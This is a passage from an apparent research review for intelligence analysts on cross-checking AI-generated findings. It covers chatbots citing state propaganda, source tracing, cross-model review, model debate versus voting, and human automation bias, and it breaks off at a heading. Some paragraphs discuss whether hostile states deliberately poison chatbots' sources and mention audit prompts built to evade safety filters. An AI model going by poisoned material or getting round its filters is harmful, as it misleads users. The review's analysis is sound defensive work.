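| Demos, in Nilsson-Julien, July 2026 | Five, including GPT-4.1 Mini, Mistral Small 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 narratives from one sanctioned outlet | Answers endorsing the outlet's material or treating it as legitimate | 16.6% |
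| NPR, July 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok, Claude | 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran | Answers that did not clearly debunk the narrative | About 25% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, November 2026 | Claude, Gemini, OpenAI Search, Google AI Overviews | Latvia's election, in Russian | Answers citing a source that a hostile state owns or influences | 34.6% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5, Mistral Large | Topics with little mainstream coverage | Answers repeating a contested or false claim | 70% and 71% |

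The studies counted different things, so the rates do not form a trend. GDI counts an answer as repeating a claim even if it does so to dispute the claim. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral did so in 20%. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a model that OpenAI had offered only to developers and has since retired.

Alyukov and colleagues dispute that the Pravda network has successfully groomed chatbots. They criticise NewsGuard's March 2025 audit for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and for failing to separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. In their test, 34 of the 416 answers cited a Pravda site, and only four of those used it to support a falsehood.

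They attribute most of the citations to data voids, topics on which reliable sources are scarce. All 34 citations came from the 320 answers to ten prompts about narrow or obscure claims, so about 11% of those answers cited the network. At the same rate, the 96 answers to the three prompts about widely debunked claims would have included about ten citations, but they included none. This supports the explanation, though three prompts is a small sample. The pattern also doesn't rule out deliberate planting, because planted material has the least competition where other sources are missing.

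The largest of these studies offers some evidence against both accounts. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues analysed 18,263 answers about Latvia's election and found that only 1% of citations to hostile-state sources were to the Pravda network. Most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions. These citations were most common on well-documented topics, where the data-void explanation predicts few. However, the answers were generally factual, whereas Alyukov and colleagues were trying to explain why chatbots cite sites that spread false claims. Data voids may still explain many of the falsehoods, even if they do not explain the citations to state media.

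The centre's view changed as it gathered evidence. bb.lv's *При запросах о выборах в Латвии ИИ на русском чаще опирается* (2026) reported that the centre's director, Jānis Sārts, said in September 2026 that deliberate poisoning of the models was the most likely explanation. He said a similar test in another country had not produced the same result. The November study instead points mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources. The rate did not rise before the election, and the pattern was similar for questions about Sweden's election, where 20.9% of Russian-language answers cited hostile-state sources. Defence24 gives a rate of no more than 0.6% for the other languages tested in Sweden.

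The more practical finding for an analyst is that the rate varied with the language of the question. In Latvia, it was 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. Five models that all search in Russian may draw on the same state-linked sources, so the analyst should repeat the search in at least one other language and compare the documents. The main text of an answer may not name these sources. According to Defence24, only 42 of 773 answers that drew on selected Russian state media named the outlet there.

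### Tracing each claim to its origin

Source tracing replaces the number of models or citations with the number of separate origins. An origin is a person, instrument or record with its own access to the event. The analyst works through one claim at a time:

1. List every document that any model cited for the claim, and note which models cited it. The list should include sources that a model named without linking to them. GDI found that Claude Sonnet 5 searched in two ways and gave citations for only one of them.
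2. Open each document. A title or a search excerpt is not enough, and a page that no longer opens should stay on the list as unchecked.
3. Find the passage that supports the claim. For a false claim that 450 Ukrainians a month died crossing the river Tisza, Claude cited an article that gave the number of deaths as 45. NPR cites research in which about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews lacked support in the cited sources.
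4. Follow the passage back to whoever first had the information. Credits to a news agency help, and so do publication times. If two articles share an unusual phrase or the same mistake in a figure, one probably copied the other or both copied a third.
5. Count the origins. If a trail ends at "officials said", its origin is unknown, and the analyst should not count it as an additional one.

A model can help with the fourth step. GDI asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, a false claim on pro-Kremlin sites. Claude replied that every report it found came from Russian state media citing the Russian defence ministry, and that it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral Large, asked the same question eight times, sometimes presented the capture as fact, sometimes attributed it to the ministry, and at least once said there was no evidence for it. Analysts can usefully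 ask every model who first reported a claim and how that source knew, but they still have to open the documents.

Blocking known propaganda sites does not replace tracing sources. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, and those sites almost disappeared from its search results. About as many answers agreed with the claims as before (10 and 13 out of 34, too few to show a difference). The Decoder reported that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting the Pravda network's sites in March 2025 but then cited the network's social media posts.

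### Five models and one press release

In a fictional case, an analyst asks five models whether a battery factory has resumed production. All five answer that it resumed in March, and together they cite four articles. The analyst traces each article to its source.

| Article | Models citing it | Where its information came from | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| National news agency | A, B, D | A press release from the industry ministry | Ministry |
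| English-language business site | B, C | The news agency | Ministry |
| Trade magazine | C, E | "Officials", with a sentence identical to one in the press release | Ministry |
| Regional newspaper | E | A translation of the business site's article | Ministry |

The five models gave eight citations to four articles, but all four articles rely on one source, and none of the journalists visited the factory. The models may have read the articles perfectly, and choosing models with less training text in common would not have changed the result.

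The ministry may still be right, since it probably knows whether the factory is running. But if it had promised in January that production would resume by the end of March, it would have a reason to announce success early. Suppose the analyst thinks the ministry would issue this press release with probability 0.9 if production had resumed and 0.3 if it had not. The release then multiplies the odds that production has resumed by three, which raises even odds to a 75% probability. Treating the four articles as independent would multiply the odds by three four times and give almost 99%.

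More articles about the announcement would not help. The Cipher Brief's former officers suggest asking of any AI-assisted answer, "what would disconfirm it?" For the factory, that means looking for evidence that would probably be different if production had not resumed:

- Satellite images could show whether lorries returned to the loading bays in March. The analyst needs images from January and February for comparison, because traffic that never stopped proves little.
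- Infrared images could show whether the production halls became warmer than they were during the shutdown.
- Shipping records could show materials arriving and batteries leaving. Records from the buyers' countries are better here, because the government that issued the press release may also control the local customs office. Shipments from old stock could still mislead.

Recruitment advertisements would be much weaker evidence, since the factory might post them whether it planned to start in March or in June.

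Suppose the analyst obtains satellite images from March that have no connection to the press release. The loading bays would be busy with probability 0.8 if production had resumed and 0.2 if it had not. Busy bays would raise the probability of the claim from 75% to 92%. Empty bays would lower it to 43%, even though all five models still answered "March".

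## Models that review or debate one another

When models working separately disagree, an analyst can pass the disagreement back to them. One model can check another's draft, or several can debate until they agree on an answer. Either way, the models exchange information, so they no longer make their mistakes separately.

Suppose model A drafts the finding about the battery factory. If model B answers afresh, it gets only the question and the documents, so A's mistakes cannot affect its answer. If B reviews the draft, it also reads A's conclusion and usually A's reasons. B may then detect that A misquoted a date, but because it starts from A's answer, "March", it is less likely to find a document that A never mentioned. In a debate, every model reads the others' answers and reasons, often several times, so if five models answer "March" at the end, four of them may have taken it from the fifth.

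Leaving an earlier verdict out of a reviewing model's prompt is safer than telling the model to ignore it, which may not work. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which an earlier score in the prompt pulled a judging model's assessment towards it, even when the model was told to disregard the score.

### Four kinds of independence

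Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, distinguishes four ways in which a reviewing model can be independent of the model that wrote the draft:

- **Context:** the reviewer has not read the conversation that produced the draft.
- **Time:** the reviewer goes through the draft once, with no memory of an earlier review.
- **Structure:** the reviewer does not work under the drafting model in a role that invites deference.
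- **Model:** the reviewer is a different model, usually from another developer.

These describe how someone sets up a review, and none guarantees independent errors. Song also varied whether the reviewer saw the original request or only the text.

Song tested cross-model review, in which one model looks for errors in another's work, on 30 artifacts written in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. According to the run logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them and then planted five errors in each. Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed the artifacts under ten conditions, with 90 sessions per condition. A program compared the reviewers' findings with the list of planted errors.

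| Reviewer | Share of planted errors found in one review | Share of findings that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, in the conversation that produced the text | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Claude, second review in that conversation | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| Claude, new session, text only | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| GPT-5.4, text only | 39.8% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text only | 29.3% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, text only | 23.9% | 34.2% |

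Starting a new session made little difference to Claude's results. A second review in the same conversation did worse, and on a score combining the two columns, it was the only condition that differed significantly from a new session. Its prompt told Claude to focus on parts it hadn't mentioned before, which may explain some of the drop.

A single review missed most of the planted errors, so a report of "no errors found" is only weak evidence that there are none. Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the reviewer catches 40% of wrong claims and never objects to a correct one. If the reviewer raises no objection, the chance that the claim is wrong falls only to 13%.

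### Pairing a reviewer from outside with one from inside

One review by Claude in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%). Two reviews by Claude, each in a new session, together found 64 (42.7%). The difference of 14 percentage points has a 95% interval of 6.7 to 22.0, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

But the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. In the 29 artifacts where no session had failed, two GPT-5.4 reviews matched 52.4% of the errors and the mixed pair matched 56.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors matched across all 30 artifacts only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

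Claude found 56 of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. If the two had detected errors independently, about 24 would have been in common, and together they would have found about 64% of the total. The models differed enough to be worth combining, but they also tended to miss the same errors.

An outside reviewer seemed to help most with prose. On the tutorials, all six cross-model conditions had higher combined scores than any of the four in which Claude reviewed its own work. On code, Claude in a new session scored highest. Song did not test these differences for significance.

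In a smaller test that was closer to an analyst's work, the reviewers looked for 43 known errors in analyses of 12 articles that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had examined. Each model reviewed each article three times. Claude found 55.8% of the errors, GPT-5.4 found 76.7%, and the two together found 86.0%. The combined figure pools six reviews per article, so it is not fair to compare it with either model's result from three.

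### False alarms and weak records

In the main experiment, roughly seven in ten findings matched no planted error. The program counted these as false alarms, though some may have been real defects that Claude had introduced by accident. Song classified 9.4% of the cross-model false alarms as caused by the reviewer's training, and in most of these the reviewer flagged a real feature or tool as nonexistent. Analysts can expect the same problem with recent events, because a model may flag a factory's reopening as false if it happened after the model's training data ends. In the fact-checking test, only about one finding in seven matched a known error.

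The experiment has other weaknesses. Song worked alone, and no one checked the automatic matching by hand. A finding could earn credit for naming the right line of text even if it described the wrong problem. The program also compared keywords with Korean descriptions, although 20 of Claude's 30 new-session reviews in the first run were in English. It may therefore have undercounted Claude's findings and exaggerated the benefit of adding GPT-5.4.

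The records of Claude's reviews contain no raw output. Song excluded one run because 92% of its finding descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files, and treated the remaining records as unverified. The main comparison used Claude's best run, which matched 56 errors, while the other two matched 37 and 29. Across all pairings of runs, mixed pairs matched 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors and Claude pairs matched 30.0% to 42.7%.

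Song also reanalysed a public dataset of early-2024 models' attempts to detect errors, in which a mixed pair did no better than two reviews by the model that had produced the answers. The main result is a reason to try an outside reviewer, but it needs repeating with other drafting models and with claims like an analyst's own.

### How a debate runs

In the usual form of debate, each model first answers alone. In the next round, each receives the question again with the others' answers and reasoning, and keeps or changes its own answer. After a fixed number of rounds, the majority answer becomes the final one. In some versions, each model reads only a few of the others' responses, or one central model combines them all.

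Instructions about tone can make a debate between models sound more or less heated without changing its result. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models discuss 50 opinion questions. Some groups used several GPT-5.6 models, and others mixed GPT-5.6 Terra with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. At each turn, a model read the question, the initial answers and the earlier exchanges, and Qian told it to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Depending on the group, models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of friendly replies and 10% to 19% of hostile ones. Yet in every type of group, models' final choices matched their initial ones in over 92% of cases.

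The study shows that a transcript full of objections is poor evidence that a finding passed a serious test. It cannot show whether the models should have changed their positions, because these questions had no correct answers.

### What the discussion adds to the vote

Debate usually does better than a single answer, but the improvement could come from collecting many answers and taking a vote rather than from the discussion. Researchers therefore measure the value of the discussion by comparing debate with a vote among models that never communicated.

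Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested five copies of Qwen2.5-7B on seven benchmarks. On average, a single copy was right 72.1% of the time, the best form of debate 73.8%, and a simple vote on the first answers 76.9%. The vote's lead came entirely from arithmetic, where it scored 99% and this form of debate scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks the two were nearly level, at 73.2% for the vote and 73.4% for debate. With Llama 3.1 8B, the vote won by about 2.5 points overall. The vote also needed fewer answers, because it used only the first round.

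Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, each debater gives a weight to every possible answer and adds one to an answer's weight whenever a peer gives that answer. Suppose a debater has a weight of 6 on March and 4 on April, so that its belief in March is 60%. A peer with the same belief says "March" with probability 0.6, which would raise the debater's belief to 7/11. If the peer says "April", the belief falls to 6/11. The average result is

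0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6

The exchange moves the belief up or down but does not change its average, which mathematicians call the martingale property. The proof assumes that debaters count their peers' answers without judging their arguments. It therefore does not rule out that real models sometimes recognise a better argument, which is the main benefit that debate is supposed to bring.

Models that discuss their answers sometimes correct one another's mistakes. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, found that answers changed from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong. Teams of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. For ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% before discussion to 87.2% after one exchange, then stayed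 level through the fifth round.

But a vote on the same number of answers worked about as well as debate. Ferreira and colleagues compared a three-round debate among three copies of a model with a vote on nine separate answers from the same model. The averages below cover 23 open-weight models, the largest with 109 billion parameters, and 100 questions from each benchmark.

| Benchmark | One answer | Debate | Vote on nine answers |
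|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU (academic questions) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens (word fragments) as the vote, because the models repeatedly processed one another's text. Even with three different models on each team, debate was right less often than a vote among the same models (88.4% versus 89.4% across 80 teams). Giving the debaters distinct personalities also tended to lower accuracy, although the personalities were extreme, including a Zen master who speaks in riddles.

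Ferreira and colleagues also found that transcripts could be longer than a model can process, with no warning to the user. Correcting this moved debate from 1.8 points behind the vote to about level with it, so some earlier studies may have underrated debate for the same reason.

Other recent comparisons also show little or no advantage for debate. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that models revising their own answers in isolation did at least as well as debating models on a hard set of academic questions. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate beat voting only slightly on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

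Debate has a better record when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. Qian cites a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues in which debate helped a judging model answer questions about an article that only the debaters could read. An analyst who cannot read a source's language is in a similar position to that judge. For an ordinary panel, one exchange is probably enough. The analyst should save the answers the models gave before the exchange, because only those are separate opinions.

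### Groups that settle on a false claim

Discussion can also move a whole group towards a falsehood. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, studied eight small models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each model appeared to have already estimated the probability that a claim was true. It then received another participant's estimate and gave a new one of its own. Dhayalkar repeated this with different claims, starting estimates and wordings, taking 73,080 measurements.

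The models often did not end up between the two estimates. Some moved away from the other estimate, and some ended up more extreme than either starting point. The two smallest, versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, also tended to raise their estimates whether the claim was true or false. If this tendency raises a group's average by two percentage points each round, a group that starts at 30% reaches 90% after thirty rounds without any new evidence.

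Dhayalkar then ran real groups of 12 copies of one model for eight rounds, and used the measurements to simulate groups of 10,000. The simulated groups came to accept false claims for four of the eight models: Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Gemma-3-4B. The real groups of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B finished with average estimates of 73% and 79% that false claims were true, which are clear errors but fall short of certainty. Groups of Llama-3.1-8B finished at 14%. Changing who could communicate with whom moved a real group's final estimate by at most 11 percentage points, while changing the model moved it by up to 82.

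The real groups discussed only four claims, two of them false, and shared estimates without presenting evidence. The much larger models in current use may behave differently. Dhayalkar suggests testing a model's tendency in pairs before using it in a group, but that test would have missed two of the four failures. In pairs, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B slightly lowered their estimates for false claims on average, yet their groups raised them. Testing the whole group on known falsehoods is safer.

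### More roles or a larger model

A system can give each model a fixed job instead of having the models debate openly. Pavlíček and colleagues built one such procedure, called a Tribunal. An advocate and a challenger each propose evidence with exact quotations, and ordinary code checks that the quotations exist. An auditor then judges what each quotation shows, without being told who proposed it or which side it was meant to support. Code derives the verdict from the evidence the auditor accepts, and if none remains, the Tribunal gives no verdict.

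The researchers compared this with larger models and with repeated votes, using 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that professional fact-checkers have examined. Every procedure used the same passages and could not search for more. Model sizes below are in billions of parameters (B).

| Procedure | Correct verdicts out of 300 | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B, one reading | 186 | 3,754 |
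| Qwen 3.5 27B, one reading | 156 | 3,824 |
| Gemma 4 31B, one reading | 157 | 3,909 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, vote of five readings | 196 | 18,678 |
| Tribunal with Qwen 3.5 9B in every role | 164 | 17,244 |
| Tribunal with Qwen 3.5 27B in every role | 156 | 16,709 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, with the 9B Tribunal's verdict replacing its own where there was one | 195 | about 21,000 |

On its own, the Tribunal scored poorly because it gave no verdict on almost half the claims. When used to correct the single 9B reading, it matched the vote of five at a similar cost. Both improved on the single reading by only about three points, and reordering the passages alone changed whether the answer was correct on 8% of claims.

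The larger models scored lower mainly because they more often answered that there was not enough information. For example, one claim named two men who had gone to prison for throwing bacon at a mosque, but the relevant passage described the prison sentence without naming the men. The 9B model accepted the claim, as the fact-checkers had, while the two larger models answered that there was not enough information. An intelligence analyst might well prefer the larger models' stricter reading. The researchers had also developed the prompt using the 9B model and switched off the models' reasoning modes, so the result does not show that larger models are generally worse at checking facts.

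The choice of auditor largely determined the Tribunal's verdicts. Two versions with the same auditor reached the same outcome on 85% to 95% of claims, even when different models proposed the evidence. Using an auditor from another model family did not reduce shared errors. The larger Qwen model and Gemma were both wrong on 124 claims when they judged alone, and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of those, probably in large part because both declined to decide so often. An auditor should therefore be chosen for its results on similar claims, regardless of who developed it.

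Checking quotations did not ensure that they were relevant. When the researchers removed the real evidence and left only passages written for other claims, the 9B Tribunal still reached a verdict on 38 of the 300 claims. For example, it rejected the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, based on a genuine quotation about a prank website called React 365.

### Checking the step where two answers part

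Another way to handle disagreement is to find the point where two lines of reasoning separate and check only that step. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, built a system called AgentAuditor to do this. It works as follows:

1. Each model answers and shows its reasoning, which the system splits into small steps.
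2. The system merges steps with the same meaning, so that the answers form a tree. The trunk holds what the models share, and each fork marks a disagreement.
3. At each fork, an auditing model reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch. It checks their facts, their logic and whether they respect the terms of the question.
4. The auditor picks a branch and moves on to the next fork. If it is unsure, the system keeps several branches and compares the complete answers at the end.

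The researchers trained the auditor on past cases where the majority was wrong and a minority was right. They used it to replace the majority vote in five existing multi-model systems, which they tested on three mathematics benchmarks and one benchmark of academic questions. Average accuracy rose by 2.7 to 3.6 percentage points, and the largest gain on a single benchmark was 5.7 points. In a debate system, average accuracy was 56.3% with a majority vote, 58.1% with a judge that read every answer in full, and 59.9% with the auditor.

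AgentAuditor's gains are clearest when most models are wrong but at least one is right, so a majority vote must fail. In these cases, it chose the correct answer 65% of the time on GSM8K and 82% on AMC, a set of competition problems. Its lead over the ordinary judge on GSM8K is uncertain, because the paper's text gives about nine points, but its table lists the judge at 6.7%, which would make the lead almost 59. A missing digit in the table would explain the conflict, since 56.7% fits the text.

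AgentAuditor also overruled about 3% of correct majorities on GSM8K and 8% on AMC. At those rates, it improves on a majority vote only if the minority is right at least once for every 24 times the majority is right on GSM8K, or for every ten times on AMC. The tests used small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, where the vote was already right about 93% of the time, AgentAuditor gained only 0.4 to 0.7 points.

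An analyst can apply the same idea by hand. Suppose two models read a customs record dated 03/04/2026, and one concludes that the battery cells arrived in March while the other concludes April. Their reasoning is the same until they interpret the date, so the analyst only needs to find out whether that customs office puts the day or the month first. This takes less work than rereading both answers, and the result depends on the office's practice rather than on which model argues better. But if both models had misread the date in the same way, they would have agreed, and the method would have given the analyst nothing to check.

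## What human reviewers add and where they fail

A reviewer who calls the customs office to ask how it writes its dates can catch an error that both models made, because the call provides evidence that neither model had. Only reading the two answers and finding them convincing adds much less. In experiments, people often abandoned their own correct judgement when several AI advisers agreed on a wrong one.

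### What a person can contribute

Martin notes that intelligence services recruit people with access to a foreign government's decisions. A model can read the resulting reports if someone provides them, but a person still has to recruit an official who puts nothing in writing. A reviewer checking the battery factory could ask a lorry driver what he has been collecting there. The driver might be mistaken, but his mistake would not come from the ministry's press release.

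Reviewers also know things that nobody has published. Someone who has followed the factory's owner for years may remember that it announced its last two reopenings too early. Someone who knows the customer can tell whether the panel answered a useful question. If the customer needs batteries by June, a correct finding about a trial run in March could still mislead, and agreement between the models would not reveal that.

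People may also make different mistakes from models, although Kohli's evidence for this came from simulated human panels. Any such difference shrinks once the reviewer has absorbed a model's reasoning. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant in a security operations centre, where analysts investigate possible attacks on computer networks. The assistant's reasoning influenced the analysts, so their verdicts were not an independent test of its accuracy. The paper suggests hiring other analysts to redo some cases.

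Finally, a person can take responsibility for the judgement. *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence*, a 2024 report from the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, concludes that whoever produces an assessment remains responsible for evaluating the accuracy and error rates of the AI methods behind it. Ellis of the CIA said that humans will continue to make the important decisions, according to The Decoder. Responsibility gives reviewers a reason to check carefully, but they can still sign off on a finding without reading the documents behind it.

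### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that people with this bias discount information that contradicts the machine. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research that distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. A reviewer makes the first kind of error by accepting a false date from the panel, and the second by failing to notice, because no model mentioned it, that the factory closed again in April.

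*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how AI advice changed medical experts' estimates of the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. The experts made each estimate first alone and then with the advice. One test was whether the estimate fell on the correct side of a 25% threshold. In 560 assessments with AI advice, the experts moved their estimates across the threshold to match the AI 67 times. Twenty-nine of those changes corrected a mistake, and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

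The paper reports this as an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560). But the 560 include assessments where the AI was right or agreed with the expert, so the rate must be higher among cases where wrong advice could have overturned a right answer. Time pressure did not change the 7% rate, but the experts' estimates were less accurate when they had to hurry. These figures are only descriptive because filtering left too little data for a formal test.

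Experts doing their own work seem less prone to automation bias than online workers doing unfamiliar tasks. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review, counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not, though its breakdown of the nine adds up to ten. Five of the studies that found it gave online workers tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Three gave experts a task from their own jobs and found much weaker evidence of bias. The four studies that found no bias also gave experts suitable tasks. The review suggests that many participants had no incentive to check the AI's advice properly.

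Analysts have that incentive, but they may lack the time. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, published in the CIA's journal, Pfaff (2026) warns that an analyst with a heavy workload may accept AI-generated text uncritically. Edmondson, in *Judgment Under Tempo*, argues that digital platforms that reward speed gradually make deeper understanding harder to sustain, and that the damage rarely appears as an immediate error. Both arguments rest on professional experience rather than measurements.

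More material can also make a reviewer worse. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) compared financial analysts' forecasts before and after FactSet, a financial data company, introduced an AI platform. The analysts' forecasts became less accurate, although their reports remained as informative about the companies as before. Forecasts from a machine-learning model showed no significant decline. One explanation in the paper is that the platform supplied more information than the analysts had attention for. A reviewer who receives five models' answers and forty citations could have the same difficulty.

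### How people respond to a unanimous panel

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports the closest experiment to a panel review, with 348 people in Japan recruited through a crowdsourcing site. Each participant read 50 short profiles and predicted either whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone would want to meet a speed-dating partner again. They recorded an answer and their confidence, read advice from one, three or five AI systems, then gave a final answer.

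The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that reach a prediction by testing one feature after another. Each tree was right on exactly 70% of the profiles, and GPT-4o turned the tree's reasons into prose. Participants were right 64% of the time on average before seeing any advice. Their final accuracy on the income task was 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one. Accuracy on the dating task was also higher with three advisers than with one, but the number of advisers made no significant difference on the reoffending task. Participants were no more accurate with five advisers than with three.

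The 89 people who had three advisers responded strongly to unanimity. In the table, "split" means that one adviser disagreed with the other two.

| Task | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority, panel unanimous | Same, panel split | Gave up a wrong answer for the majority's right one, panel unanimous | Same, panel split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
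| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

A single dissenting adviser roughly doubled or tripled the share of correct answers that people kept, but also made them more reluctant to give up wrong ones. These effects nearly cancelled out. When a person initially disagreed with the panel's majority, their final answer was right in 53% to 57% of cases if the panel was unanimous and 47% to 51% if it was split.

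Following a unanimous panel was therefore sensible on average. It is still a serious weakness in a reviewer, because comparing the models cannot reveal mistakes they all make. On the income task, people who had first written down the right answer abandoned it about four times in five when the panel was unanimously wrong. However, the participants had little other information. They could not consult a source or phone anyone, and few people in Japan are likely to have known much about American incomes in 1994.

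Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, used language models as the advisers. They had 127 people in Britain and the United States discuss statements of fact and questions of value with three GPT-4o agents in a group chat. In one condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, one agent opposed the participant and two supported them. In a third, one agent opposed the participant at first and the other two joined it later, one at a time.

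On factual statements, unanimous opposition changed opinions fastest, and by 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations more than the gradual condition, depending on the stage. A gap of 0.7 means the average person in one group changed more than about 76% of people in the other group. Midway through the chat, confidence had also risen 0.67 to 0.80 standard deviations more under unanimous opposition than with a lone dissenter. In the gradual condition, confidence rose later and ended 0.77 standard deviations above the lone-dissenter condition.

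The gradual condition resembles a debate in which models switch sides one after another. Lee and Lee suggest that people experience this as accumulating evidence even when no one has offered any. Some participants instead became suspicious when agents switched sides without explanation. The agents' sides depended on the participant's opinion, so the experiment measures influence and can't show whether people ended up closer to the truth.

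Repetition by one model has a similar effect. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that people relied more on a model when its responses were consistent, but found no evidence that correctness affected reliance. Participants in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) saw ten answers to one prompt, and some took the overlap between them as a sign of reliability. In a small think-aloud study, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants said that seeing ChatGPT repeat an answer made them more confident. Ding's tests of GPT-4.1 showed that a model can repeat a wrong answer very consistently.

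### Reviewers who overrule a correct answer

A reviewer can also do harm by rejecting good answers. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when the people alone were more accurate than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was more accurate. The experiments used older systems, but the problem gets worse as models improve, because more of the answers that a reviewer rejects are right.

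*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which participants received AI advice in several forms. When participants overrode the advice, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. The form of the advice changed how often people agreed with the AI but barely changed how well they told good advice from bad.

The paper's figures show why agreeing more often paid off. Each extra percentage point of agreement with correct advice came with 0.88 points less rejection of wrong advice. Accuracy would have stayed constant only if that loss had been 3 points, which implies that the AI was right about 75% of the time. The net gain was therefore about half a point of accuracy for each point of agreement:

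0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 0.88 = 0.53

So people in this experiment would have done better to trust the AI more, while the pathologists lost more than they gained by following it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes research finding that people are often overconfident in AI, but also research finding that they become more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes rise. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants partly fit the second pattern. They defended their own answers most, and gave up the fewest wrong ones, on questions about reoffending, where the instructions stressed real-world consequences.

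Reviewers can wrongly overrule the panel or wrongly defer to it, but review is still worth keeping. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical of the panel, or more trusting, would reduce one of these errors but increase the other. Better evidence can reduce both, so reviewers should have to name the document or observation that justifies overruling the panel or giving up an earlier judgement to agree with it.

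### Intelligence analysts and managers

We found no trial in which intelligence analysts reviewed AI-generated findings, whether from one model or several. The nearest is *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), a randomised experiment with 32 analysts recruited through the Laboratory for Analytic Sciences at North Carolina State University. They made 2,544 judgements about whether images were real or AI-generated, and training made them better at telling the two apart. Spotting a fake photograph is a different skill from noticing that a cited report doesn't support a claim. Still, each analyst made about 80 judgements, which shows that a few dozen analysts can provide enough for a useful trial.

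Training may also reduce automation bias. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Defense One (2026) that a study of military cadets suggests this, though he said the cadets' training is probably not representative of the armed forces.

Surveys of managers show what managers believe about AI errors, but they don't measure how well anyone catches those errors. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, November 2026) reports a survey of UK business leaders by GWI, a market research company. In it, 81% of the leaders said AI was an everyday tool, and 56% said they had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading. The 56% counts leaders who had done so at least once, so it is not an error rate for their decisions. Some leaders use one AI to check another, which catches only the mistakes that the two don't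 share.

The survey also found that 84% had seen at least one negative consequence of inaccurate AI output in their business. Woollacott describes the share reporting financial losses as "more than half (26%)", but 26% is just over a quarter. GWI sells survey data, so it has a commercial interest in showing that AI answers need checking.

*Checking, checking* (Sandle, 2026) concludes from a separate survey that human involvement in AI-driven decisions is sensible and necessary, but organisations should not treat it as a guaranteed safeguard. The experiments are better evidence for this conclusion than managers' confidence, because the researchers knew which answers were right.

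### A review protocol

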